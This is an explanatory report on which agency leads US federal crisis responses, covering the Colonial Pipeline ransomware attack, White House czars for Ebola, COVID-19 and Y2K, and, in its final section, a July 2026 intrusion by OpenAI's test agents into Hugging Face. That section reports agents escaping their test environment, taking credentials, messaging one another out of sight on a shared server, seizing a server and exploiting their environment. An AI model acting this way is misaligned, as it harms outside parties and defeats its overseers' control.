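The White House's *The Biden-Harris Administration Has Launched an All-of-Government Effort to Address Colonial Pipeline* (2021), a May 11 fact sheet, shows how many agencies handled part of the problem. The table draws on this fact sheet, the hearing and the Monday briefing.

| Agency | Its usual responsibility | Its part in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Pipeline security, including cybersecurity | No public role in leading the response; ordered new security measures afterwards |
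| Department of Energy (DOE) | Energy supply | Led the federal response, estimated shortages and held daily calls with Colonial |
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, part of the Department of Transportation | Pipeline safety | Eased staff qualification rules so that Colonial could run some lines by hand |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, also part of Transportation | Truck drivers' hours | Allowed longer shifts |
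| CISA | Helping victims of cyberattacks and warning others | Passed on warnings; had no request from Colonial for technical help as of Monday |
| FBI | Criminal investigation | Identified the ransomware and helped recover most of the bitcoins |
| EPA | Fuel standards | Let stations sell gasoline that did not meet local rules |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Pipeline rates and access | Stood ready to make Colonial give some deliveries priority, if a shipper asked |

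Even a single measure could require action by two departments. American law generally reserves shipping between US ports for American vessels. The Department of Transportation checked whether enough of these ships were available to carry fuel up the coast, but only the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could approve an exception.

TSA wrote a plan for pipeline emergencies in 2010. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Gordon 2021), GAO testimony, lists TSA, the pipeline safety agency, DOE and the FBI as the agencies with principal roles under the plan. TSA was to coordinate information sharing, and the safety agency was to work with the operator to restore service. During the Colonial shutdown in May 2021, DOE did much of the information sharing and much of the work with the operator.

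The plan was a poor guide to a cyberattack anyway, because it was eight years older than CISA and TSA had never revised it. TSA told GAO that CISA's creation had not meaningfully changed its approach to pipeline security, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2019). But representatives of four pipeline associations told GAO in 2019 that their members found it less clear how to report a cyber incident than a physical one, partly because so many agencies had a role.

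### Why the White House chose the Department of Energy

Congress created TSA after September 11 to protect air travel and also made it responsible for pipelines and surface transportation, as Robert Knake of the Council on Foreign Relations explained in GBH's *Beyond airports, TSA also manages pipeline security. That could be a problem* (2021).

Sherwood-Randall named DOE as the lead agency at the Monday briefing without giving a reason. The most likely reason is that the government's most urgent job was to keep fuel moving, and TSA could contribute little to that. DOE's statisticians track fuel stocks and could estimate which areas would run short first. The department also works with oil and gas companies as the sector agency for energy, and a 2015 law had made it the lead sector agency for energy cybersecurity. DOE therefore had a reasonable claim to lead, even though TSA regulated pipeline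 security.

Sherwood-Randall's experience may have helped. She had been deputy energy secretary under President Obama and had dealt with Colonial's pipeline before, according to Axios' *Inside the White House response to Colonial hack* (2021).

According to the White House, Granholm told reporters on Tuesday that DOE and the White House were leading the response together. Sherwood-Randall and Brian Deese, the president's chief economic adviser, had begun assembling a team of White House and cabinet officials on Friday, and they held calls several times a day. When DOE needed something from another department, it could therefore turn to officials who worked directly for the president, which many lead agencies cannot do.

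### How CISA learned of the attack

Colonial called the FBI first, reaching its Atlanta office on Friday morning. The FBI said it would set up a second call and include CISA. That call took place just after noon, about seven hours after the employee found the note. The FBI also brought in its San Francisco office, which specialized in DarkSide.

On Tuesday Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told senators that Colonial had never contacted his agency directly. "We were brought in by the FBI", he said, according to ABC17 News. He did not think Colonial would have called CISA otherwise, and he agreed with Senator Rob Portman that this was a problem, Utility Dive reported.

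Blount disputed this a month later before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. He said Colonial had relied on the FBI's promise to include CISA because it had many other agencies to call that day, and that it would have called CISA itself if the FBI had not. This is plausible, since Colonial contacted several other agencies. But no rule required Colonial to call CISA, so CISA's access depended on the FBI's decision to invite it.

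CISA's larger problem was that it still knew little on the fifth day. Wales testified that the agency had received some information fairly quickly but was waiting for technical details about what had happened inside Colonial's network, which he wanted so that CISA could protect other potential victims. Eric Goldstein, another senior CISA official, told CNN (2021) that Colonial's contractor was still investigating which weakness the hackers had used and had not shared the answer with the government. CNN also described tensions within the administration over the government's limited access to Colonial's systems.

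Blount testified that from the beginning he had told the contractor, the security firm Mandiant, to answer questions from the FBI and CISA. Both accounts could be true, because Mandiant may not have had firm answers by Tuesday. Wales himself said the wait was not surprising so early in an investigation.

Some information spread quickly. Colonial gave the FBI and CISA technical traces of the attack, such as internet addresses the hackers had used, and Blount said other companies soon received them. The FBI issued an alert on Monday, and the two agencies published joint advice on Tuesday evening. These warnings could help companies recognize DarkSide, but until investigators knew how the hackers had gotten in, CISA could not tell other pipeline companies whether they had the same weakness.

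Colonial gave the FBI more information than it gave CISA. By Saturday afternoon the company had given the FBI details of the bitcoin account involved in the payment, and in June the Justice Department announced that it had recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins.

### Whether a formal coordination group existed

The public record does not show that the government formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for Colonial. The fact sheet called the body that met an "interagency response group", Axios called it an "ad-hoc interagency team", and Nextgov's *Energy Department Leading White House Interagency Response to Pipeline Attack* (2021) used the term "task force".

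The government probably did not form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for the Colonial shutdown. The White House was publicizing almost everything else it did about the pipeline, and in the previous five months it had announced such groups for SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange. Unlike those groups, the Colonial team had an overall lead agency, which Presidential Policy Directive 41 does not provide for, and much of its work concerned trucks, ships and fuel standards.

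If there was no group, the government may have broken its own rule, which requires one when a significant incident affects a company on its secret list of critical companies. The operator of a pipeline that supplies nearly half of the East Coast's fuel seems an obvious candidate for that list.

The lack of a formal designation probably did little harm during the shutdown, because the FBI, CISA and DOE were already meeting. It may have mattered more afterwards, because the review required of a formal group does not apply to an improvised team.

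### How much the lead agency mattered

Blount repeatedly praised the decision to give Colonial one main contact. He spoke to DOE every day at 5 p.m., with the other agencies listening. If an official asked for something Colonial could not know yet, an expert from another agency could explain why. Blount said this saved time for already overstretched managers, and he recommended that Congress designate a single point of contact for future attacks.

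Colonial's chief executive had some reason to be generous about the government's role, since senators were criticizing his company's security and he needed the government's goodwill. But his account is specific, and without DOE's calls Colonial would have had to brief each agency separately. The arrangement also helped agencies issue waivers within days.

Colonial had more than one government contact, however. DOE handled fuel supply and the restart, while the FBI and CISA dealt with the company separately on the investigation. This worked because the two subjects needed different people, and neither group had to wait for the other. In the Flight 800 investigation, by contrast, the NTSB and the FBI needed the same wreckage.

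Colonial made nearly all the decisions that determined how long the shutdown lasted. It stopped the pipeline, hired its own experts, chose which systems to repair first and decided when to restart. Sherwood-Randall told reporters that the company was responsible for restarting the pipeline safely, and that the government's job was to analyze the effects and find ways to relieve shortages.

Those measures could replace only a small part of the missing fuel. A tanker truck typically holds about 9,000 gallons, so matching the pipeline would have taken roughly 11,000 truckloads a day. Longer shifts and heavier trucks could help particular towns, but the shortage could not end until Colonial restarted.

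Paying the ransom was also Colonial's decision. The FBI has long discouraged such payments because they encourage more attacks. Yet when reporters asked on Monday whether the administration had advised Colonial, Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, said that this was typically a private-sector decision and that the administration had offered no further advice. Colonial had already paid by then. The firmest legal limit was the Treasury's ban on payments to people and groups on its sanctions list. DarkSide was not on the list, and the FBI had told Colonial so on Friday.

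It is unclear whether the payment shortened the shutdown. Blount said the hackers' decryption tool worked but was imperfect, and the company's backups turned out to be good. He did not know the backups were good on Friday night because Mandiant needed days to check them.

An official with the power to order an earlier restart might have spared drivers some of the shortage, since by June Mandiant had found no evidence that the hackers had reached the pipeline's controls. But nobody could be confident of that on the first weekend, and an official in Washington would have known less than Colonial's engineers, who considered running the entire pipeline by hand and concluded that repairing the essential business systems would be faster. As with BP in 2010, the government depended on the company's knowledge as well as its equipment.

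The quick choice of DOE to lead therefore helped keep the federal response orderly, but it probably did not bring about the restart. The case is also a fairly easy test of leadership, because it involved one company that wanted to cooperate and no agency appears to have contested DOE's role.

### TSA's pipeline office before the attack

GAO had warned about TSA's pipeline work more than two years before the shutdown. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) found that the pipeline security office had shrunk from 14 staff in fiscal year 2013 to one in 2014. By 2018 it had recovered to only six, for more than 2.7 million miles of pipeline.

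The office's information was also outdated and incomplete. It had not updated its tool for ranking pipelines by risk since 2014, and the tool used 2010 figures for how much each pipeline carried. For five years it had not tracked whether companies followed the recommendations from its main security reviews. The operators of at least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems had told TSA that they had no critical facilities, perhaps because TSA's definition of the term was unclear.

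By June 2021 the office had grown to 34 employees, and TSA had carried out most of GAO's recommendations. But in a May assessment, TSA had concluded that it needed 41 percent more staff and lacked people with cybersecurity expertise.

TSA also relied on voluntary guidelines. The Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Security* noted that TSA had not issued regulations and that the industry considered them unnecessary. Colonial had put off a voluntary TSA review of its cybersecurity. Blount denied refusing the review and blamed the delay on the pandemic and an office move.

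A stricter TSA might not have prevented the attack. Blount said TSA's review was mostly a questionnaire and probably would not have found the old account, which Colonial's own security tests had also missed. A rule requiring a second form of identification for all remote access would have been more likely to stop the attack, but only if Colonial had remembered that the account existed.

### Mandatory rules and the dispute over TSA's role

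TSA issued its first mandatory cybersecurity directive for pipelines three weeks after the attack. From May 28, 2021, the companies it covered had to report cyber incidents to DHS and appoint a cybersecurity coordinator. They also had to compare their defenses with TSA's guidelines and report any gaps by the end of June.

A second directive in July went further, requiring specific protective measures, a plan for recovering from an attack and an annual review of the design of each company's network security. The kind of review that Colonial had postponed was now mandatory. Each directive lasted a year, but TSA renewed them, and in November 2024 it proposed permanent rules based on them.

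In 2018 two FERC commissioners from different parties, Neil Chatterjee and Richard Glick, urged Congress to move pipeline security from TSA to an agency that understood energy better, and suggested DOE. After the Colonial attack Glick, by then FERC's chairman, called for mandatory pipeline standards like those Congress had authorized for the electric grid after the 2003 blackout.

The argument for moving pipeline security regulation from TSA to energy officials was that they understand what happens when a pipeline stops, and that FERC already oversees mandatory cybersecurity standards for electricity. The move would also have reduced the chance that one agency would regulate a pipeline's security while another led the response to an attack on it. The main argument for keeping TSA as the regulator was that it belongs to the same department as CISA. A transfer would also have meant building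 a new program while attacks continued.

Congress left the responsibility with TSA. The speed of the 2021 directives weakens the case for a transfer, because it shows that TSA already had the power to impose rules and had chosen not to use it. The staffing figures are a better argument against TSA, although Congress could give it money to hire more people.

### Plans and incident reporting in 2026

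TSA has been slower to fix its emergency plan. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019) recommended an update, but as of December 2025 TSA was still revising the 2010 version and expected to finish by June 2026. Officials said they were aligning it with national documents, including the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which is also out of date.

The Colonial attack also strengthened support in Congress for making companies report to CISA. A 2022 law requires critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but the requirement takes effect only when CISA completes the rule. CISA missed the legal deadline and then expected to finish by September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Poireault (2026) reported on September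 28 in *US*, a feature for Infosecurity Magazine, that the rule was still forthcoming and important details remained uncertain.

Even under the rule, a utility may have to report the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a post by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber.

CISA would not have learned of the Colonial attack any sooner under a 72-hour reporting deadline, because the FBI had the agency on the phone within hours. A deadline also could not have produced technical findings that Mandiant did not yet have. It would help more when a victim pays a ransom and tells no one.

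## Appointed crisis czars from Ebola in 2014 to COVID-19

During the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, the Department of Energy could ask White House officials for help when it needed something from another department. Presidents sometimes go further and appoint one person to coordinate a whole response from the White House. That person's official title is usually coordinator, but journalists and members of Congress tend to say czar. Barack Obama appointed one for Ebola in October 2014, and Donald Trump and Joe Biden each appointed one for COVID-19.

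### What a czar can and cannot do

A czar's main advantage over a lead agency is access to the president. A czar can take a dispute straight to the president or the president's closest advisers instead of sending it up through White House committees, and the departments know this. Departments in a dispute may also find a czar's decision easier to accept because the czar belongs to none of them. And a czar can combine the departments' funding requests into one and lobby Congress for it.

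A czar has very little legal authority and cannot order a quarantine, approve a vaccine or spend a department's budget. The czar's staff is usually small and partly on loan from the agencies. The Senate does not confirm White House advisers, so a president can fill the post in a day, but senators have no chance to question the choice. A czar's influence disappears if the president stops listening.

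### Who led the Ebola response before October 2014

The Ebola epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone killed more than 11,000 people between December 2013 and November 2015. The *Report of the Independent Panel* (2016), a review of the Ebola response at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that the department commissioned but did not control, describes several changes in who led the American response in 2014. The CDC sent staff to Guinea in March and in practice led the department's work. That spring the White House asked a different part of HHS, the Office of Global Affairs, to coordinate the government's work in West Africa. In August the disaster office of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) became the operational lead.

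The August change followed weeks of argument, which Konyndyk, who led USAID's response, describes in *Struggling with Scale* (2019). The CDC wanted to share leadership, but USAID's disaster office insisted on a single leader. As a compromise, USAID led the field team, with a CDC deputy in charge of health. USAID thought this put the CDC's staff under its team leader, but they continued to report mainly to Atlanta. The panel heard that the arrangement worked well. Konyndyk recalls cordial relations but says the two teams worked largely in parallel for the first month, without a common strategy.

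Funding further distorted the agencies' roles. USAID and the CDC had almost run out of money for the year, but Congress let the Pentagon move $750 million in leftover war funds to the Ebola response. The White House then pressed USAID to use the military wherever it could. It assigned the Pentagon to manage treatment units in Liberia, then transferred the job to USAID, which could do it faster and at half the cost. Konyndyk writes that this took weeks.

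The domestic response had no clear leader. On September 30, doctors in Dallas diagnosed Ebola in Thomas Eric Duncan, who had arrived from Liberia ten days earlier. The hospital had sent him home on his first visit, and two of his nurses caught the disease. Separate groups on the National Security Council staff handled homeland security and foreign disasters, and neither had clear authority over an outbreak that involved both. USAID spoke to the public about West Africa, the State Department about evacuating sick Americans, and HHS and the council staff about cases at home.

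After Katrina, Congress created an assistant secretary for preparedness and response at HHS to coordinate the department's work in domestic health emergencies. The panel found that HHS did not make full use of this office in 2014 or clearly give the job to another one. The secretary's office took over instead. Some parts of the department kept following their existing plans and others did not, so outside agencies had to deal with several HHS offices at once.

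### What Klain changed

Obama appointed Ron Klain on October 17, hours after one of the Dallas nurses was moved to a federal hospital in Maryland (Miller 2014, *Obama appoints Ron Klain as Ebola czar*). Klain, a lawyer, had been chief of staff to Vice Presidents Al Gore and Joe Biden. Lisa Monaco, the homeland security adviser, was already working on the response (Dooley 2014, *President Obama Names 'Ebola Czar'*). The White House's *President Obama Names Ron Klain to Coordinate the U.S. Response to Ebola* (2014) placed Klain below Monaco and Susan Rice, the national security adviser. In practice, Konyndyk writes, he had a direct line to the Oval Office.

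In September, cabinet members were discussing details such as how to staff treatment units in Liberia. Klain instead held regular meetings for the officials who knew most about each problem, whatever their rank, and left larger questions to the cabinet.

One of those questions was whether to ban travel from the affected countries, as many members of Congress wanted. Aid groups warned that they could not recruit doctors if a ban might keep them from coming home. Konyndyk credits Klain with taking the issue to Obama within days, after it had been stuck between agencies for months. Under the resulting plan, travelers from the three countries had to arrive at one of five airports, where they received a thermometer and a cell phone. Local health departments then monitored them for 21 days. US Customs and Border Protection could identify these travelers with a system it had built after September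 11 to look for terrorists.

The agencies had probably done much of this work before Klain arrived. Screening began at Kennedy airport on October 11, and the CDC announced the monitoring rule on October 22, five days after his appointment. He may have sped up the final decision, but he had little time to design the policy.

His effect on the budget is clearer. He completed the administration's emergency request and presented it to Congress, which approved about $5.4 billion in December without requiring a travel ban. The request followed the roles set out in the government's strategy, so agencies had less reason to compete for one another's work. But the panel found that cases had peaked before state and local health departments could use their share.

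### Separating Klain's effect from the epidemic's course

Klain could not have caused the turning point in Liberia. New cases there began to fall in late September, about three weeks before his appointment and well before most of the American-built treatment beds were available. A CDC model published in September had projected up to 1.4 million cases if nothing changed, and the final number was a little over 28,000. Konyndyk points out that the model did not estimate the effect of safe burials and behavior changes, both of which turned out to matter a great deal. The two nurses were the only people who caught Ebola in the United States, and both fell ill before Klain started.

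The better case for Klain is that he made the government work more smoothly. The panel, whose five members included Thad Allen, the admiral from the Katrina and Deepwater Horizon responses, concluded that Klain's appointment ensured that HHS and other agencies coordinated. Its conclusion is stronger evidence than Konyndyk's because its staff interviewed more than 200 people, while Konyndyk relied on 19 senior officials and his own experience. But the panel gave few details of what Klain did.

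Critics thought Obama should not have appointed a czar. *The Ebola Outbreak of 2013–2014* (Florance, Carafano and Kaniewski 2015), a report from a task force at the conservative Heritage Foundation, described Klain as a political operative with little public health experience who stayed out of public view. It argued that Obama should have used the officials with legal responsibilities, especially the assistant secretary for preparedness, whom it called "invisible". It also criticized his administration for closing a White House biodefense office in 2009. The Daily Signal called the appointment "symbolic and ineffectual".

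Konyndyk replies that Klain's inexperience helped him, because no agency feared that he would overrule its experts. The critics are right about the assistant secretary, and the panel's findings support them. But an assistant secretary in one department could hardly have settled disputes among the Pentagon, USAID and the customs service. Klain could deal with those disputes, but the confusion inside HHS remained, as the panel described in 2016.

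### The White House office that followed

The National Security Council began an official review of the response in February 2015, contrary to the Daily Signal's further complaint that Obama had never commissioned one. Twenty-six departments and agencies took part. Christopher Kirchhoff, who wrote the resulting report, says in an article reprinted by Majalla that it planned for a future epidemic ten or a hundred times more difficult than Ebola. The report did not become public until 2020.

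Afterwards, the White House created a permanent directorate for global health security and biodefense to monitor threats and coordinate responses, so that the next president would not have to improvise. In May 2018, the Trump administration dismissed its head, Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, and dissolved his post (Morrison 2018, *Health Security Downgraded at the White House*). The Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed a new Ebola outbreak the day before. Trump officials later said they had merged the staff into another directorate and continued the work. Either way, the office was no more permanent than a czar's post, because a president could close it without asking Congress.

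### The changes of lead in COVID-19

The lead changed more often in the first months of COVID-19 than it had during Ebola.

| Date | Who | Role |
|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2020 | Alex Azar, secretary of HHS | Chaired the new White House Coronavirus Task Force |
| February 26 | Vice President Mike Pence | Took charge of the task force |
| February 27 | Deborah Birx | Became White House coordinator, reporting to Pence |
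| March 19 | FEMA | Took over federal operations from HHS |
| June 15 | HHS | Took back the teams it had given FEMA |
| January 20, 2021 | Jeffrey Zients | Became White House coordinator, reporting to President Biden |

Even the first change was unclear. After Trump put Pence in charge, Azar said that he was still the task force's chairman.

Putting FEMA in charge contradicted the government's 2017 and 2018 plans, under which HHS would lead in a pandemic with FEMA's support. HHS had tested the arrangements in a 2019 exercise, Crimson Contagion, and its January 2020 report recommended that the two agencies make sure their plans set out who did what. Their plan for COVID-19, finished on March 13, the day Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act, still had HHS in the lead. On March 18, Trump and Pence told FEMA's administrator that his agency would lead. According to the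 DHS inspector general's audit, *Lessons Learned from FEMA's Initial Response to COVID-19* (2021), FEMA had no strategic guidance that clearly explained the new roles.

FEMA's assessment of its own work, *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021), contains two different accounts of the change. Senior leaders told the reviewers that the lines of authority were clear, but managers and staff in FEMA's national response center said they were uncertain who could make decisions. Many did not know about Trump's instruction or the video conference in which he told the governors about it. Directive 44 added to the confusion because officials kept using the term "lead agency" after the emergency declaration, even though the directive's rules for lead agencies do not apply to Stafford Act operations.

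HHS handed over eight teams, which worked on problems such as testing and medical supplies. Most had one leader from HHS and one from FEMA. Staff could not tell whether the two were equals, and some received conflicting orders. Leaders of the response center and the teams reported that the groups handling supplies and data often took directions from the White House task force, sometimes without the center's chief knowing. Senior officials believed that the center had been included. The staff are probably the better witnesses on this point, since they received the orders.

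It is harder to show that this confusion caused deaths. The inspector general found serious problems with requests for masks and ventilators. One state asked for 6 million N95 masks. FEMA approved 4.5 million and recorded delivering 1.4 million, and its officials could not tell auditors what had happened to the rest. But the auditors blamed weak software controls and a lack of training, and some of the faulty records dated from before FEMA took over. A worldwide shortage would also have left many hospitals without supplies no matter who led the response.

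Trump had good reasons to bring in FEMA, which had logistics staff, regional offices and access to disaster funds. It organized 249 flights that cut the delivery time for foreign medical supplies from at least a month by sea to about five days. FEMA also praised Pence's task force for making quick decisions and removing obstacles. But some states unhappy with FEMA's answers bypassed its regional offices and appealed directly to the White House. A powerful official at the top can encourage this, because people who dislike an agency's decision can appeal to that official instead.

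Birx, a physician who had run the government's global AIDS program, had the medical experience that Klain lacked but less influence with the president. Her expertise could not make up for losing Trump's support. By August 2020 he was also taking advice from Scott Atlas, a radiologist who opposed many of the restrictions she favored. Birx spent much of the fall visiting states to persuade governors directly.

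### Zients and the vaccines

Zients was a businessman and former budget official who had helped repair the government's health insurance website in 2013. Biden created his post by executive order on his first day in office and had him report directly to the president. This gave Zients a clearer position than Klain or Birx, but he also started at a better time. Regulators had authorized two vaccines in December 2020, and a joint program of HHS and the Pentagon had ordered hundreds of millions of doses.

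Biden promised 100 million vaccinations in his first 100 days, and the country reached that number in about two months. The goal was modest, since health workers were already giving nearly a million doses a day when he took office. The daily rate had more than tripled by mid-April. Better organization probably helped, but so did the growing supply.

The limits of the post became clear in August 2021, when the administration announced that most adults could get booster shots from September 20, before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had finished reviewing the evidence. Only the FDA could authorize the shots, and it later did so for a narrower group, mainly older people and those at high risk.

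### GAO's high-risk designation

In January 2022, a year after Zients started, GAO put HHS's leadership of public health emergencies on its list of high-risk government activities. The Associated Press (2022) noted that the designation carried no immediate penalty but was a signal for Congress to pay special attention. GAO's complaints included poor communication and trouble establishing clear roles, according to KTVZ's *HHS is at ‘high-risk’ of failing to respond to future public health*.

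The problems predated COVID-19. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, testimony from 2023, traces them through more than a decade of emergencies, including the H1N1 pandemic, Ebola, Zika and several hurricanes. GAO had made 115 recommendations to HHS by the time of the designation. Healthcare IT News' *Congressional watchdog calls HHS approach to public health emergencies 'high risk'* reported that the department had carried out 33 of them and that 72 were still open. One of the most important was to document who was responsible for managing the medical supply chain, which FEMA and HHS had both handled in 2020.

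HHS has more legal power over other agencies than it uses. A law allows it to make agreements under which it takes operational control of their emergency medical staff and equipment. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024) reports that HHS had never made such an agreement. HHS officials said the national guidance was sufficient and no agency had refused to work with them. This does not address the problem FEMA's staff described in 2020, when agencies were willing to cooperate but their employees did not know whose instructions to follow.

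### The year 2000 computer problem

John Koskinen's appointment as Y2K czar in February 1998 shows how a czar can work when there is enough time. President Clinton chose Koskinen, a former senior budget official, to lead a council with members from every department. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900, a fault that could affect banks, power plants, hospitals and government payments on the same day.

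Koskinen had a small staff and did not take over anyone's repairs. Each agency had to fix its own systems and work with the industries it knew best, so the Department of Energy dealt with electricity companies and the financial regulators with banks. Koskinen followed their progress, pressed those that were late and was the public spokesperson. In October 1998 Congress made it legally safer for companies to share information about their readiness.

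Few serious failures followed on January 1, 2000, although the Pentagon temporarily lost the ability to process images from some spy satellites. How much Koskinen contributed to this success is hard to know, because several countries that had prepared far less also had few problems. It also helped him that everyone knew the cause of the fault and the date it would strike, which gave him 23 months to find out which agencies were behind. Officials facing a sudden software failure in the same industries would not know the cause or the date in advance.

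### What made the difference

Appointing a czar early is not enough to prevent confusion about who is giving orders. Pence and Birx took over about five weeks after the first confirmed American case of COVID-19, while Klain arrived roughly seven months after the CDC sent its first Ebola team to Guinea. Yet there was more confusion under Pence. COVID-19 spread far more easily than Ebola and affected every state, which makes the comparison partly unfair, but the conflicting instructions came from how officials had organized the response.

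High rank is not enough to coordinate a response either. Pence was the most senior of these officials, but his task force sometimes gave instructions to teams that also answered to FEMA and HHS. Klain mostly settled questions between agencies and left operations to them. By October 2014, USAID and the CDC had agreed on a strategy for West Africa and on who would carry it out, so he had an agreed plan to coordinate. In March 2020, the White House changed the operational lead while staff were already at work.

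The panel on Ebola suggested that HHS consider a design close to Koskinen's, dividing a response into definable parts, each with its own leader reporting to one overall coordinator. The Heritage task force wanted the government to choose the lead agencies well in advance. These proposals are compatible, since a president could still appoint a coordinator during a crisis, and that person would start with agencies that already knew their roles.

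## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share AI models and datasets. The agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, were doing hacking exercises that OpenAI had given them in a closed test environment. They got out of the environment and looked for material that would help them with the exercises. They reached some internal data and credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models on its platform.

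The damage was small compared with that of a hurricane or a pipeline shutdown. But as with Flight 800, it was unclear at first whether the event was a crime or an accident, and this time no federal agency publicly took the lead.

### Five days from crime to accident

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report and a timeline in Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

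| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 9 to 13 | The agents carry out the attack, and from July 11 they are inside Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown party and says it has told law enforcement |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research network |
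| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence and realize they may be investigating the same incident |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face had good reason to treat the intrusion as a crime. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement agencies. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still named no suspect. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint.

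OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out themselves that OpenAI's agents were behind the intrusion. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized what its agents had done, according to Reuters reporting summarized in Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*.

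After Flight 800, the FBI suspected a crime for 16 months. In the Hugging Face case, that suspicion faded in five days, mainly because OpenAI recognized its own agents and admitted it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the FBI could have ended up looking for a criminal who did not exist. The handoff rule that Congress wrote after Flight 800 does not apply to computer intrusions.

A federal coordinator might have made the connection sooner. OpenAI was already talking to Hugging Face on July 17, although it is unclear whether Hugging Face had found the server name by then. If the two companies had compared evidence that day, OpenAI could have stopped the tests before July 19, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own network, some using keys left over from the earlier activity. But no lead agency could have shortened the attack on Hugging Face, which ended three days before the company disclosed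 it.

### OpenAI's account and its critics' account

OpenAI described the intrusion as an unintended result of the models trying to solve their test. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. OpenAI said the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity.

The dispute over who noticed first is partly about wording. OpenAI wrote on July 21 that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Critics pointed to the Reuters report that OpenAI had noticed nothing until after the FBI knew. OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alarm on July 19, but about activity in the company's own network. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on July 20, a week after they had stopped attacking it.

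The critics have a stronger case about the earlier warnings, several of which appear in OpenAI's own report:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a shared software server and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents that were using this server to communicate and to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
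- On July 5, investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, replaced it and resumed the hacking tests on July 7.

OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported evidence that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their proper tools did not work.

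OpenAI had its own version of a lead-agency dispute. According to its report, the agents' behavior did not fit neatly into the company's categories of safety and security incidents, and recognizing that behavior could require specialists from several teams. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. The company has since promised to specify which teams must take part in such cases and who may pause or end a test. An outside agency investigating in June would have faced the same problem, because the people who understood the models and those watching the network were in different groups.

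### Why the hacking law fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that a person who did what the agents did would almost certainly face charges. But nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the act as it stands.

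Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, took the opposite view at a Senate hearing in September. He argued that the published reports would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee." The substitution shows how serious the acts were, but it also adds a person who knew the access was unauthorized, which prosecutors lack.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the defense gets weaker with each incident, because only the first company could say it did not know its agents were capable of this. The argument is plausible for later cases, although knowing that agents might break into some computer is different from knowing that they are breaking into a particular one. For the same reason, the warnings in May and June are good evidence that OpenAI was careless but much weaker evidence that it knew about the attack on Hugging Face.

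The lack of intent also affects which agency should lead. Directive 41 covers accidents too, so the FBI still had a claim to lead the threat response. But once OpenAI came forward, little of the FBI's usual work remained, because the source of the attack was known and OpenAI was shutting the models down. The remaining questions were why the controls had failed and whether other laboratories had the same weakness. The Safety Board answers such questions after plane crashes. The nearest equivalent for computer networks was the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members the administration had dismissed in January 2025.

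Directive 41 also assumes that the attacker and the victim are different parties. OpenAI was partly both, because its agents had broken into its own network as well as Hugging Face's. CISA could offer OpenAI help as a victim, but the directive gave no agency the power to make it stop a test or switch off a model. OpenAI made those decisions itself. It reported that it had shut down its work with the family of research models by July 23. It stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25, and found and shut down one more version on July 29.

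### What the federal government did in public

| Body | Known actions | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Received Hugging Face's report, according to Reuters; declined to comment to Fortune | Whether it opened a case, or closed one after July 21 |
| CISA | Its acting director, Nick Andersen, spoke in August about a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI | Whether it helped either company or warned others |
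| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department | None | Whether it examined the models |
| White House | Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation | Whether anyone there chose a lead agency |

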